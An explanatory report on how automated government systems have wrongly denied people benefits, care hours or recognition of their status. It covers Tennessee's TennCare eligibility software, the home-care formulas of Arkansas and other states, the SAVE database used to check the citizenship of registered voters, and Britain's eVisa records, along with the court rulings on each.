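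Eligibility in the disputed categories depended on a person's past. Someone who receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit, gets TennCare automatically. Some people lose SSI when another Social Security payment takes them over its income limit, but federal law lets certain groups of them keep Medicaid. One group is "disabled adult children", who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI when, for example, they began to receive benefits through a parent who had died or retired. TennCare ignores their Social Security income. For people in another category, called Pickle after the law that created it, TennCare ignores only the cost-of-living increases since their SSI stopped.

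Michael Hill qualified as a disabled adult child, but when TennCare moved his data into TEDS, the conversion put him in the Pickle category. Suppose the limit was $900 a month and he received $1,300 from Social Security, of which $200 came from later cost-of-living increases (these figures are invented too). He would have $1,100 of countable income under Pickle, which is over the limit, but none as a disabled adult child. TEDS correctly found that Hill had too much income for Pickle, but it then began to end his coverage when it should have found him eligible as a disabled adult child.

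The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes how such mistakes persisted. Until April 2023, TEDS did not properly load the markers that identified disabled adult children and certain disabled widows and widowers. Staff could search for the markers elsewhere in the data but did not do so consistently. TennCare's questionnaires did not ask about past SSI until September 2023, so nothing prompted people to supply the missing information.

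In May 2023 TennCare warned Patrick Guyton that his coverage would end, because an employee had looked for his eligibility marker in the "normal place" and not found it. His mother wrote on the response form that he was a disabled adult child, and she attached a care plan showing that he also qualified in a second category. TennCare failed to consider what she sent. The employee who handled the case had relied on the same incomplete record as the software.

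TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system, and sent her letters to the wrong address. When nobody answered them, TennCare's eligibility system, TEDS, ended cover for Davis and her five children. A hospital cancelled two of her operations, one of them to prevent pregnancy. In 2024 KFF Health News reported that she became pregnant before she could rebook, developed a dangerous complication and gave birth prematurely. TennCare could not tell which other families it had grouped wrongly, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

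The state argued that TEDS was designed to check every category, and that wrong results came from bad data, staff mistakes or other defects. In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw rejected this argument because TennCare was responsible for both its computer system and its staff. He found that TennCare had failed to consider all the categories consistently before ending people's coverage, and that this discriminated against disabled people. TennCare had also told everyone it refused that it had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage", which was untrue for people in the categories that TEDS could not reliably assess. Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

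Given the judge's reasoning, auditors of such a system would have to follow real people with known histories through it and check that each ends up in the right category. An auditor who read only the code might well find a test for every category, but if the software runs a test on an empty field, the claimant is no better off than if the test did not exist.

Crenshaw ruled against the plaintiffs on some points, finding that TennCare did have a system for accommodating disabled people, "even if in name only", and that they had not proved its in-person help inadequate. He also acknowledged that TEDS worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

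Appeal figures suggest that many other decisions were wrong or premature. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ending or renewing coverage and resolved 84% of them in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of these people may have won because TennCare finally processed a form, rather than because TEDS had misapplied a rule. The count leaves out anyone who, like Davis, never received the letter and missed the deadline.

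Judge Crenshaw wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. He sent the two sides to mediation over what TennCare should have to do. WKMS (2024) reported that they had 30 days to choose a mediator and up to four months to agree on a plan. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) clarified that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal. KFF Health News described the ruling in its 2026 article on Michigan but mentioned no later appeal or remedy.

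### What the 2025 law adds

President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law introduced new Medicaid restrictions, most of which start after the November 2026 elections. States are paying Deloitte and other companies millions of dollars to reprogram their eligibility software in time. Many of the restrictions do not apply to children, older people or disabled people, so the software must determine why someone qualifies for Medicaid as well as whether they do.

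The law requires some recipients to work or study but exempts those who are "medically frail". A woman with cancer who has Medicaid because her income is low has had no reason until now to prove to the eligibility office that she is ill, but her coverage may soon depend on it. At the time of the Tennessee trial, TEDS did not record people's disabilities. Staff could see whether someone was in a disability category, but TennCare had no way of its own to identify disabled people who qualified on another basis, such as being a parent. A state with similar records cannot find all its frail recipients by searching those records. It would need medical data from elsewhere or would have to wait for people to come forward.

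The exemption has already reached the courts. Law360's *Judge Mulls Pausing Medicaid Work Rule For 'Frail' Recipients* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts considered suspending part of the rule governing how states decide who is frail. In late October 2026, North Carolina's attorney general won a federal ruling against a new Medicaid restriction that threatened coverage for an estimated 64,000 North Carolinians with cancer and other serious illnesses, according to WWAY's *Federal judge ends Medicaid restrictions against patients with serious illnesses* (2026).

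States must also distinguish between kinds of lawful immigrant. Tutor (2026) reported in *4,300 refugees, asylum seekers cut from TennCare* that Tennessee began removing about 4,300 lawfully present immigrants from TennCare on 1 October. For these immigrants, an entry showing only "lawfully present" is no longer enough, and someone recorded in the wrong immigration category can now lose their health cover.

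### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

Once a state finds someone eligible for help at home with washing, dressing or eating, it must decide how many hours of help to pay for. In Arkansas, nurses used to set the hours after an assessment. The maximum was 56 hours a week in a programme for younger disabled people and 48 in one for older people.

In 2016 the state merged the two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and took the decision away from the nurses. An assessor still interviewed each person, but a formula now sorted people into groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. The formula used about 60 descriptions of a person's symptoms, conditions and treatments, according to Colin Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge. Most groups received fewer than 40 hours a week. People could get more if they met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe.

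Lecher reported that the formula cut home care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who had assessed her could not add any back. A person's need for help varies by degrees and depends on details such as the layout of a bathroom, but the formula gave everyone in a group the same allowance.

The formula also contained mistakes, including two that Lecher described. The software vendor had used a version that left out diabetes-related problems, and it had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. Even if an assessor recorded such a person's condition perfectly, the calculation would still be wrong, and neither the assessor nor the person could see this. The errors emerged only during a lawsuit, when lawyers could question the people behind the formula.

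Arkansas said that the old system had been open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new one was more objective. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, recounts that recipients replied that the state had no evidence of such bias. Officials also said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, but recipients said the state could not produce data on either increases or cuts. Without that data, nobody could tell whether the formula had distributed care more fairly or had mainly reduced it.

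### Two rulings and a federal objection

Two courts ruled against Arkansas, but neither decided whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. In October 2016 federal judge D. Price Marshall found that the state's notice to a 90-year-old woman did not adequately explain why the state was cutting her hours. The state rewrote its notices but kept the formula.

On 14 May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that Arkansas had adopted the rules behind the formula without giving the public proper notice, and barred the state from using the formula until it gave that notice. The department responded with an emergency rule that authorised the formula again. Griffen suspended that rule within days and found the department in contempt of court.

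The Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who had brought the case proposed that nurses resume setting the hours. The state asked the federal Medicaid agency, which paid about 70% of the programme's costs, whether it could award hours without the formula. George Failla, a deputy director at the agency, replied that the state had to use the assessment method named in its federal agreement. He added that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018.

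Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid called this a response to a "very short and slanted" letter from the state. He said that before 2016 Arkansas had combined an electronic assessment with nurses' discretion, and argued that no federal regulation required a formula. This history suggests that discretion was possible in principle, but the state's current agreement named a method, and the federal government could withhold money if Arkansas departed from it. Officials said they had no way to admit new people. By mid-June 870 applications were waiting, and 1,360 people already in the programme were due for their yearly assessment.

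Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such assessment systems, advises states to let staff adjust a formula's results, and to let existing recipients keep their hours or lose them only gradually. He said Arkansas ignored this advice, and he called what it did "really stupid". He doesn't think recipients need to understand the formulas ("My washing machine isn't simple," he said), and he still defends them as a research-based way to share out limited care.

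The comparison is weak in one respect, because the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while someone who receives 32 hours of care cannot tell whether a correct calculation would have given her 40. Around 2011, Idaho introduced its own formula for home-care budgets, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, so nobody affected could check the result. A lawsuit later established that Idaho had built the formula on deeply flawed data, most of which it had thrown away. People could appeal, but according to Richard Eppink, the lawyer who challenged the formula, those who heard the appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

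Disputes continued after Arkansas adopted a different assessment in 2019. The new method reduced the weekly hours of Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, from 33 to 24. She appealed in time to keep her hours until a hearing, but the state cut them anyway, according to a lawsuit that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described in February 2020. She was skipping about one meal a day and lying for hours in soiled clothing. The lawsuit alleged that for twenty months the department had assigned nobody to check which appeals should have stopped a cut, a problem that changing the formula could not fix.

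### One person, five answers

Every state uses some automated tool to decide who qualifies for home care. Federal law limits most of this care to people who would otherwise need a nursing home or similar institution, but each state defines that level of need. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Upturn, compared the formulas of four states and Washington, DC. All five start from the same questionnaire, the interRAI Home Care assessment, which has more than 250 questions.

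The researchers ran one person's anonymised answers through all five formulas. This person lived in Missouri and had received home care for years, but lost it when the state changed its formula. They had survived a stroke and had heart failure, lung disease, diabetes, severe pain, incontinence and constant trouble with balance. They needed some physical help with dressing their lower body and keeping clean, and they needed someone to set things up before they could bathe or use the toilet.

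| Place | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Eligible | Fitted one of four profiles |
| Mississippi | Eligible | 87.5 points, 50 needed |
| Missouri | Ineligible | 9 points, 18 needed |
| Washington, DC | Ineligible | 7 points, 9 needed |
| New Jersey | Ineligible | Fitted none of three profiles |

New Jersey's profiles all require difficulty with at least three everyday activities. For someone without cognitive problems, that means needing physical help, which this person needed with only two. Missouri gives points for set-up help only with eating. Washington counts set-up help, but this person still had too few points. The formulas also use different parts of the questionnaire. New Jersey's uses 11 questions and Nebraska's uses 72.

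New Jersey is stricter than Washington in some cases and more lenient in others. Someone who needs moderate physical help with exactly three activities, and has no other difficulties, qualifies in New Jersey but scores only 3 of the 9 points needed in Washington. If that person moved from New Jersey to Washington, they could lose their care without any change in their health.

One person's answers cannot show how often the five places disagree, and the researchers chose someone whom Missouri had already rejected. The disagreement also does not prove that any of the formulas is faulty, because states may lawfully be more or less generous. It does show that a score such as 9 out of 18 reflects each state's decisions about which difficulties should count and how much, and is not purely a measurement of need.

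Missouri's revisions show those decisions being made. When the state published a draft formula in 2018, Upturn and a legal aid group tested it on a sample of real assessments and found that it would disqualify as many as 66% of people who were then eligible. A consulting firm found that a later version would disqualify 19%. The state estimated 8% to 9% for the final version, which it fully introduced in October 2024. Osman and colleagues argue that the state adjusted the formula until the number of refusals was acceptable, though the figures could also have fallen this way if the state was fixing a bad draft. To show that the final version was better at identifying people who need care, Missouri would have to compare its results with separate evidence of need. The researchers found that most evaluations of these formulas seem to examine only how many people qualify.

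The comparison also showed that the questionnaire itself can miss some people. For everyday activities, the assessor records the most help that someone needed in the previous three days. A person whose pain comes and goes may have three good days and score as independent. Two assessors would agree on that score, so the tool would look reliable even though the score misrepresented the person's usual needs. Washington previously used a seven-day period. When advocates objected to the shorter one, the city replied that it reduced memory errors, and that anyone assessed in an unusual week could ask for a new date or a reassessment. Those options help only people who know that the three days matter.

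A questionnaire can also narrow a written rule without anyone amending it. Nebraska's regulations on bathing refer to "each part of the body", but the interRAI question leaves out washing one's back and hair, so a person who cannot reach her own back scores as needing no help. In Missouri, the same regulations govern nursing homes and home care. A nursing-home assessor can give points to someone who needs help on stairs, but the home-care formula uses a question that excludes stairs. A person can therefore score as too independent for help at home when a nursing-home assessor would score their needs higher.

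Nebraska's designers had instructions to keep the number of people losing care low. Their consultants pointed out that the new formula approved a larger share of people than the formulas of five other states did, and asked whether officials wanted to tighten it. One official declined. According to minutes that Upturn obtained, the official was "more concerned about someone not being found eligible that should have been" than about someone being wrongly approved.

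## American citizens flagged as noncitizens by the SAVE database

Many states now check registered voters' citizenship with SAVE, a federal system that searches several government databases. SAVE has repeatedly flagged American citizens as possible noncitizens because their entries in those databases are outdated or missing. Similarly, Tennessee ended some disabled people's health cover because its software looked for a marker that was missing from their records.

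### From benefit claims to voter rolls

SAVE stands for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements. It dates from 1987, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it today. Its original purpose was to help agencies check whether immigrants qualified for benefits such as health care. An official entered one applicant's immigration number, and SAVE searched Homeland Security's files. This suited the purpose because immigrants claiming benefits would normally have such a number.

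Election offices rarely used SAVE because they had to pay for each query and seldom knew voters' immigration numbers, according to Friedman and Orey (2026) in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. SAVE also returned no information about citizens born in the United States.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered Homeland Security to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS then connected SAVE to the records of the Social Security Administration, which cover most Americans. Officials could now search by Social Security number and upload a whole voter roll at once. In June, David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, said his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

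Election officials had long wanted a way to check voters' citizenship. Most states only ask new voters to swear that they are citizens, and earlier attempts to check with state data had gone badly. Texas abandoned one in 2019 after it misidentified thousands of citizens as noncitizens.

### One query, step by step

To illustrate the actual process, suppose a nurse moved from Peru to Texas in 2010, got a Social Security number that year, and became a citizen in 2019. Texas uploads her details with the rest of its voter roll.

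SAVE first checks the nurse's Social Security record, which still shows the status she had in 2010, when she last contacted the Social Security Administration. The agency has warned that its citizenship data are only a "snapshot" from a person's last contact with it, as Fair Elections Center's *Eligible Voters at Risk* notes.

Because the record marks her as foreign-born, SAVE next tries the Homeland Security and State Department databases. Homeland Security has a record of her naturalisation, which would confirm her citizenship. But Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* explains that, as of December 2025 at least, SAVE could not search those files without her immigration number, which the Social Security Administration often does not have. The Center, which is suing over voter removals in Texas, says many results therefore rest on old Social Security data alone. If she has a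 passport, SAVE might still identify her as a citizen. USCIS added passport data in late 2025, and an official told Missouri that this was why one voter had come up as a noncitizen in October and as a citizen in a later search.

USCIS staff may then check her case by hand, but reports conflict on whether this happens. In July 2025, Fair Elections Center reported that searches by Social Security number would skip the manual review that older searches had required. The Washington Times (2026) reported the following May that USCIS does check manually when SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. The agency may have changed its practice between the two reports.

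If nobody finds a Texas voter's naturalisation record, USCIS returns her name to the state as a potential noncitizen. It also refers flagged voters to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation, because falsely claiming citizenship on a registration form is a crime. By March 2026 it had referred more than 20,000 names.

When SAVE flags a naturalised citizen as a noncitizen, Texas passes her name to her county, which may look for other evidence of citizenship or just write to her demanding proof. She stays on the roll if she sends her naturalisation certificate before the deadline, but if the letter goes to an old address, the county may cancel her registration, and she might not find out until she tries to vote.

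### Citizens without a record

The nurse's citizenship is on file somewhere, so a better search could find it. Other people are citizens, but no official has ever recorded it. USCIS told The Washington Times that these people account for the most common errors, and described two situations.

A baby born abroad to American parents can be a citizen from birth. The parents can apply for an official record, but the child's citizenship does not depend on it. If they never apply, the child may reach adulthood as a citizen with only a foreign birth certificate.

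A child can also become a citizen automatically through a parent. For example, a girl might arrive at eight as a permanent resident (a green card holder), and her father might naturalise when she is fourteen. If she meets the legal conditions, she becomes a citizen without applying or attending a ceremony. Government databases may keep listing her as a green card holder for the rest of her life.

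Linking more databases helps these two people only if they have dealt with the government as citizens, for instance by getting a passport. Otherwise there is no record of their citizenship to find, and someone has to examine their parents' documents to determine whether they are citizens by law.

Even citizens born in the United States may have gaps in their records. The Social Security Administration began collecting citizenship data only in the 1970s, so an older person's entry may be blank. In December 2025, several states' chief election officials also warned Homeland Security about the records of married women who had changed their names.

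The United States has never had a register of all its citizens. In 2018 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights warned that SAVE was not comprehensive and missed some naturalised citizens and some people born abroad to American parents (Brennan Center, 2025). USCIS nevertheless advertised the new version as "a single, reliable source" for verifying citizenship, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025). SAVE now searches more records than it did in 2018, but the agencies that hold those records collected them for other purposes.

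### How a small error rate produces many false accusations

The government told the Supreme Court that by September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270. Even if every flag were wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of the voters it checked.

This figure is little comfort to someone who has been flagged. She is more interested in how many of the 28,635 are citizens like her, and the answer depends heavily on how rare noncitizens are on voter rolls. A citizen whom SAVE flags is a false positive, meaning a person wrongly identified as having the trait the system looks for. The share of flags that are wrong is

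(C × f) / (C × f + N × d),

where C is the number of citizens checked, f is the chance that SAVE flags a citizen, N is the number of noncitizens checked and d is the chance that it flags a noncitizen.

Suppose SAVE wrongly flags only one citizen in 10,000 and correctly flags nine out of ten noncitizens. The table applies these invented rates to three groups of a million people.

| Noncitizens per million | Noncitizens flagged | Citizens flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
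|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 360 | 100 | 22% |
| 26 | 23 | 100 | 81% |

The tool has the same error rates in every row. In the first row, one person in ten is a noncitizen, as might be the case among people claiming a benefit, and almost every flag is correct. The last row uses roughly the rate that Utah found in April 2026, when it audited more than 2 million voter records and identified 27 noncitizens and 25 probable ones. When noncitizens are that rare, a tiny error rate among the many citizens produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Moving SAVE from benefit claims to voter rolls could therefore have made its flags much less reliable even if its error rates had stayed the same.

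The middle row is close to the best available estimate. Friedman and Orey's 7 December 2026 study for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that 22% of the flagged people it examined were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026). If the same share held everywhere, about 6,300 of the 28,635 would be citizens, or roughly one in 10,300 voters checked.

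But *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the 22% comes from only four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data. They may not resemble the rest of the country. Nissenbaum describes the finding as "at least" one in five, and it makes sense to treat such figures as minimums because a citizen who never answers the county's letter isn't counted as wrongly flagged.

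In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 voters as noncitizens. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The status of the other 58 was unknown, so the error rate could be anywhere from 14%, if all 58 were noncitizens, to 83%, if all were citizens. Frank Phillips, who runs the county's elections, removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but suspected that most of those flagged were citizens.

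The errors also mainly affect people born abroad. If this group made up a tenth of the 65 million voters (another invented figure) and accounted for all 6,300 errors, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 of them. The rate would be higher for those who naturalised recently and have no passport.

USCIS reported a much better number to Congress, saying its accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before. It also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports the checks, told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy with that for a government program". The 98% measures how often USCIS staff reached the right answer in manual reviews, not the share of flagged voters who are noncitizens.

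### Texas sends letters

Texas uploaded its whole roll of more than 18 million voters, and in October 2025 it announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of them. The state sent the names to 177 counties and told them to investigate, but gave them little guidance. Some counties simply wrote to everyone on their list.

The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, had better evidence because it requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting one. The Fulcrum reported that the state had not checked the 2,724 names against the department's records before sending them out, and several county officials told The Texas Tribune that they had not thought to check either. Officials who did check often found proof of citizenship on file, which cleared three of the nine voters on Potter County's list.

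ProPublica and the Tribune obtained results from 97 of the 177 counties. At least 87 flagged voters in 29 counties turned out to be citizens. Overall, more than 5% of the voters flagged in the responding counties turned out to be citizens. That share is well below the 22% in Friedman and Orey's study, but many flagged voters had not replied, so their status remained unknown. The share was much higher in some small counties. In Moore County, six of the eleven people flagged were eligible to vote, and in Duval County all three were.

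Reports differ even on the count for a single county. The Tribune reported that 11 of the 97 people flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the licensing department. The Washington Times put the number at 65, citing a county filing, and later reported testimony that it was a quarter of those flagged.

In October 2026, officials in Texas and in Maricopa County, Arizona, announced a combined 125 cases of noncitizen voting that they had confirmed or referred for investigation, according to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026). Together, the two places have more than 20 million registered voters. These cases concern people suspected of voting, so they do not show how many of the 2,724 people were wrongly registered.

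### Missouri suspends voters first

Missouri began more cautiously, checking only about 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to doubt. This should have raised the share of correct flags, because noncitizens were likely to be more common in that group. But the group probably also included many naturalised citizens, whose Social Security records are the most likely to be out of date. SAVE flagged more than 1,200 people in just seven of the state's larger counties.

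In early November 2025, USCIS sent corrected results to Missouri and four other states after discovering that some people it had flagged were citizens. Missouri drew up its lists from the corrected data, but they still contained hundreds of errors. The state told county officials to block everyone on the lists from voting while it checked their citizenship.

The officials soon recognised neighbours and colleagues. In Boone County, the second name belonged to a man whom an election worker had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony. The city of St. Louis refused to suspend anyone, on its lawyer's advice. About 70 county clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

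In January 2026 the state issued shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters whose names it had removed from them. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. The state planned to write to the voters still listed and give them 90 days to prove their citizenship. When reporters asked Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, whether suspending voters before verifying the results had been a problem, he said that was a "good point".

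In Texas, flagged voters could normally keep voting until they missed a deadline, whereas in Missouri they could lose their vote before anyone had asked them a question. Missouri's lists did get shorter without every citizen on them having to send in papers, partly because clerks who knew the voters complained, though officials in large cities are less likely to recognise a name.

### The government's defence

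Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledges that the system cannot always find the latest information about people born abroad. He argues that a SAVE result only shows whether the system could confirm someone's citizenship, and that the state must decide what to do next. He also denies that the launch was reckless or untested.

Friedman and Orey's findings partly support him. They concluded that SAVE performs poorly when used alone to determine citizenship but is useful as a first screen, and it found people in Denton County who should never have been registered. The same distinction applied to Robodebt, where an average income was a fair reason to ask a question but did not prove that someone owed a debt.

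A screen like SAVE works only if someone then checks the people it flags. USCIS left that check to the states. The Texas secretary of state's office said it was not an investigative agency and left the check to the counties, and many counties left voters to prove their own citizenship. Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and had been an American citizen for years, was one of the twelve in Denton County who had to send proof, and she said she had no idea why.

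The government's totals can also mislead. In July 2026, Homeland Security reported about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the roll.

### The court fight

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center challenged the overhaul in court in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them and blocked the expanded system. She found that the agencies had no legal authority to build it and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). She also cited evidence that officials had "wrongfully canceled" some valid registrations, The Washington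 Times reported in June 2026. But her ruling was based mainly on how the government had pooled and shared people's data, so a more accurate SAVE would have faced much the same objection.

On 4 September, an appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the ruling, and ordered a faster appeal. The government went to the Supreme Court, which on 25 September allowed it to use the expanded system again for the time being. Federal law forbids states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election but permits inquiries about individuals. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order prevented the government from helping with those individual inquiries as well.

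Three justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registration or have to prove their citizenship before voting. But Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program*, expected little effect on how elections run and thought the decision might even be "a small win" for the accuracy of voter rolls. With the midterm elections five weeks away, election experts also expected a limited immediate impact, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

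The plaintiffs told the Supreme Court that, after 65 million checks, the government had not released an error rate for the new system. To calculate one, the government would need to find out what happened to the people SAVE flagged, including those who never replied.

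## Britain's online-only proof of immigration status

Immigrants in Britain usually start the check on their status themselves, when they want a job, a flat or a flight home, whereas an American state can run its whole voter roll through SAVE without the voters knowing. They prove their status with an eVisa, an online record that has replaced cards called biometric residence permits. Millions of those cards expired on 31 December 2024, even where the holder's permission to stay lasted longer. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has issued more than 10 million eVisas and says the vast majority of people use them without problems.

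### From a log-in to a share code

A man starting a new job signs in to his Home Office account with a security code sent by text or email. He asks for a nine-character share code and gives it to his employer, who enters it on a separate government website to see whether he may work. *The Digital Status Crisis* (2025), by the3million, describes these steps. The group represents EU citizens in Britain, who were the first to have a status they could prove only online.

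According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors*, the eVisa system works out a person's status afresh each time by searching dozens of separate databases, rather than retrieving a fixed document. An eVisa can therefore show a change as soon as it happens, which a card cannot. But a status that appears correctly one day may appear wrongly the next, and the holder may find out only when an employer asks for it.

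Permission to stay comes from a Home Office decision or directly from an Act of Parliament, so a faulty web page does not cancel it. But since 2014, under a policy known as the "hostile environment", the law has required many organisations to check that permission. The Court of Appeal's *Refugee and Migrant Forum of Essex and London & Anor* (2025) lists checks for jobs, rented homes, benefits, free hospital care, bank accounts, driving licences and student loans. An employer who hires someone without the right to work risks a fine or prosecution, but if the employer wrongly turns someone away, the applicant bears most of the harm. A person who has the right but cannot prove it may therefore be no better off than someone who doesn't have it.

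### Permission that continues without a document

Many immigrants receive permission to stay for 30 months at a time and must apply for more before it runs out. The Home Office often doesn't decide until after the old permission would have expired. Section 3C of the Immigration Act 1971 automatically extends that permission, on the same conditions, until the application and any appeal are over. Since no official decides to grant this "section 3C leave", nobody sends the applicant a notice of it. In 2019 it covered 370,015 people. The average wait was about 12 months, according to evidence from the Refugee and Migrant Forum of Essex and London (RAMFEL), a charity that took the Home Office to court over section 3C leave.

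A card cannot prove section 3C leave because nobody knows in advance when that leave will end. An eVisa can, so people on this leave stood to gain more than most from the new system. But the Home Office introduced eVisas gradually, with new grants of permission, and did not give them to people already on section 3C leave. The last groups joined the system in November 2024. In *Refugee & Migrant Forum and Adjei v SSHD* (2026), the Court of Appeal calculated that some people could lack digital proof until May 2027. It added that some card holders had been able to switch to an eVisa before their permission expired, so the remaining gap may be smaller.

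Without an eVisa, these people depend on a check that only the employer or landlord can request. If the Home Office hasn't answered a landlord within two working days, an automatic email allows the letting to go ahead. It aims to answer employers within five working days, but if it is late, the employer still has no proof. A confirmation lasts only six months, so someone who waits a year may have to ask the employer to request the check twice.

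Cecilia Adjei, a healthcare support worker from Ghana, lost two weeks of work during one period of section 3C leave and three weeks during the next because the employer check was late. She had permission to be in Britain throughout. RAMFEL estimated that a third of its clients suffered serious disadvantage in 2021 because they could not prove section 3C leave. Eleven were suspended from their jobs and ten could not take up new ones. People with problems are more likely to approach a charity, so the proportion among all 370,000 or so was probably lower.

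Adjei and RAMFEL won in the High Court in 2024, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in November 2025. Sir Nicholas Underhill, who had also written the judgment against Sharon Pantellerisco, accepted that some people suffered real harm, but the claimants had to prove the policy was irrational. They had not shown that the Home Office could abandon its timetable and issue hundreds of thousands of digital records at once. Their remaining argument, about children's interests, failed in February 2026, largely because they had not identified at the start which decision they were challenging. Underhill still saw "real reason to doubt" that the Home Office had considered those interests when it planned the change.

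### New passports, old visas and other people's records

An eVisa holder who renews a passport must link the new one to their account before travelling. In a letter to the Home Office, the3million and the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (2025) listed seven faults in this process. Some people had no option to add a document, and some dual nationals could link a passport only by posting it to Liverpool. The system also mishandled the limit on how many letters of a name fit in a passport's machine-readable text. It rejected other people's updates because it wrongly registered a change of name.

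Accounts can also show an outdated status. One man's account displayed his expired student visa instead of his new spouse visa for almost half a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, found that the Home Office had broken that law. In August 2025 the system showed about 4,000 people with settled status, which is permanent, as having the temporary version. The Home Office also admitted that 48,000 records contained data from more than one person. The3million's *eVisa Problems* (2026) cites an August 2026 Guardian report that a woman was stranded in Spain because the system had mistaken her for her twin sister.

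Sometimes the record is accurate but its owner cannot access it. Citizens Advice told the3million about children in care whose accounts a parent or former carer had set up. The children no longer lived with that adult and did not know the answers to the security questions. GYROS, a charity that helps migrants in poultry and meat factories, said 92% of these workers could not produce a share code on their own. Some relied on "advice sharks", who kept their log-in details and charged them for access.

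Whether an eVisa works also depends on the person checking it. Between April and June 2026, 26 people told the3million that they had struggled to prove to an airline or other carrier that they had the right to travel, and seven of them could not travel as planned. One traveller got an error message from the website. The app asked for an update that involved scanning a QR code from her device, which she could not do with only one device. She phoned her husband in Britain, who got a share code from his laptop, but the gates had closed by then.

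### Nine months with the wrong condition

A woman named in court as Suarez was entitled to claim benefits, but her eVisa wrongly showed that she had "no recourse to public funds", a condition that bars people from most of them. Her solicitors describe her as a vulnerable adult in Deighton Pierce Glynn's *Home Secretary facing legal action over eVisa system issues and linked policies*. She was refused benefits and had to live on limited asylum support payments for months longer than she should have. The Home Office corrected the entry only after she started a legal claim. Computer Weekly reports in *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* that the problem lasted nine months.

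BSC, a refugee who had survived trafficking, brought a similar claim. For six months, her eVisa showed the name and date of birth from when she was trafficked. Her solicitors said this retraumatised her and put the benefits she lived on at risk.

The judge who heard their case found that the Home Office had fixed some other people's records only after those people threatened or began legal action, and then fairly quickly. This suggests that the records were not hard to correct, and that most of the delay came before anyone with the power to correct them had looked properly at the case.

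### Two ways to report a mistake

The minister Mike Tapp told Parliament in *Visas* (2025) that the Home Office has had an online form for eVisa errors since December 2024. According to the Home Office's *eVisas* guidance, people can use it if their details or status are wrong, they can see their eVisa but cannot get a share code, or a technical error stops them viewing it. A friend, employer or lawyer can fill it in for them. The department aims to fix most problems within five working days and complex ones within 15.

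People change a name or add a new passport through their account rather than the form. The guidance does not cover which route to take if the account rejects the passport, and people who reported problems to the3million complained that staff kept sending them back to the same website.

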